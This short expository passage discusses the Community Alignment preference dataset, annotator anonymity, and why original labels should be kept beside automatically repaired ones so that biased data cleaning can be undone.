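*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which has labels from 3,603 people in five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, which is enough to notice someone whose labels are disputed far more often than other people's, but not to detect small differences. The project promised annotators anonymity. A dataset can keep that promise and still record which labels came from the same person by giving each annotator a random code.

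Its published instructions were for people to follow their own opinions instead of an outside standard, so a committee's disagreement with a label doesn't make the label wrong.

Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints, so developers should also keep the original label beside every repaired one, with the reason for the change and the models that voted for it. If the committee later turns out to have favored long answers, developers can then restore the labels it changed.
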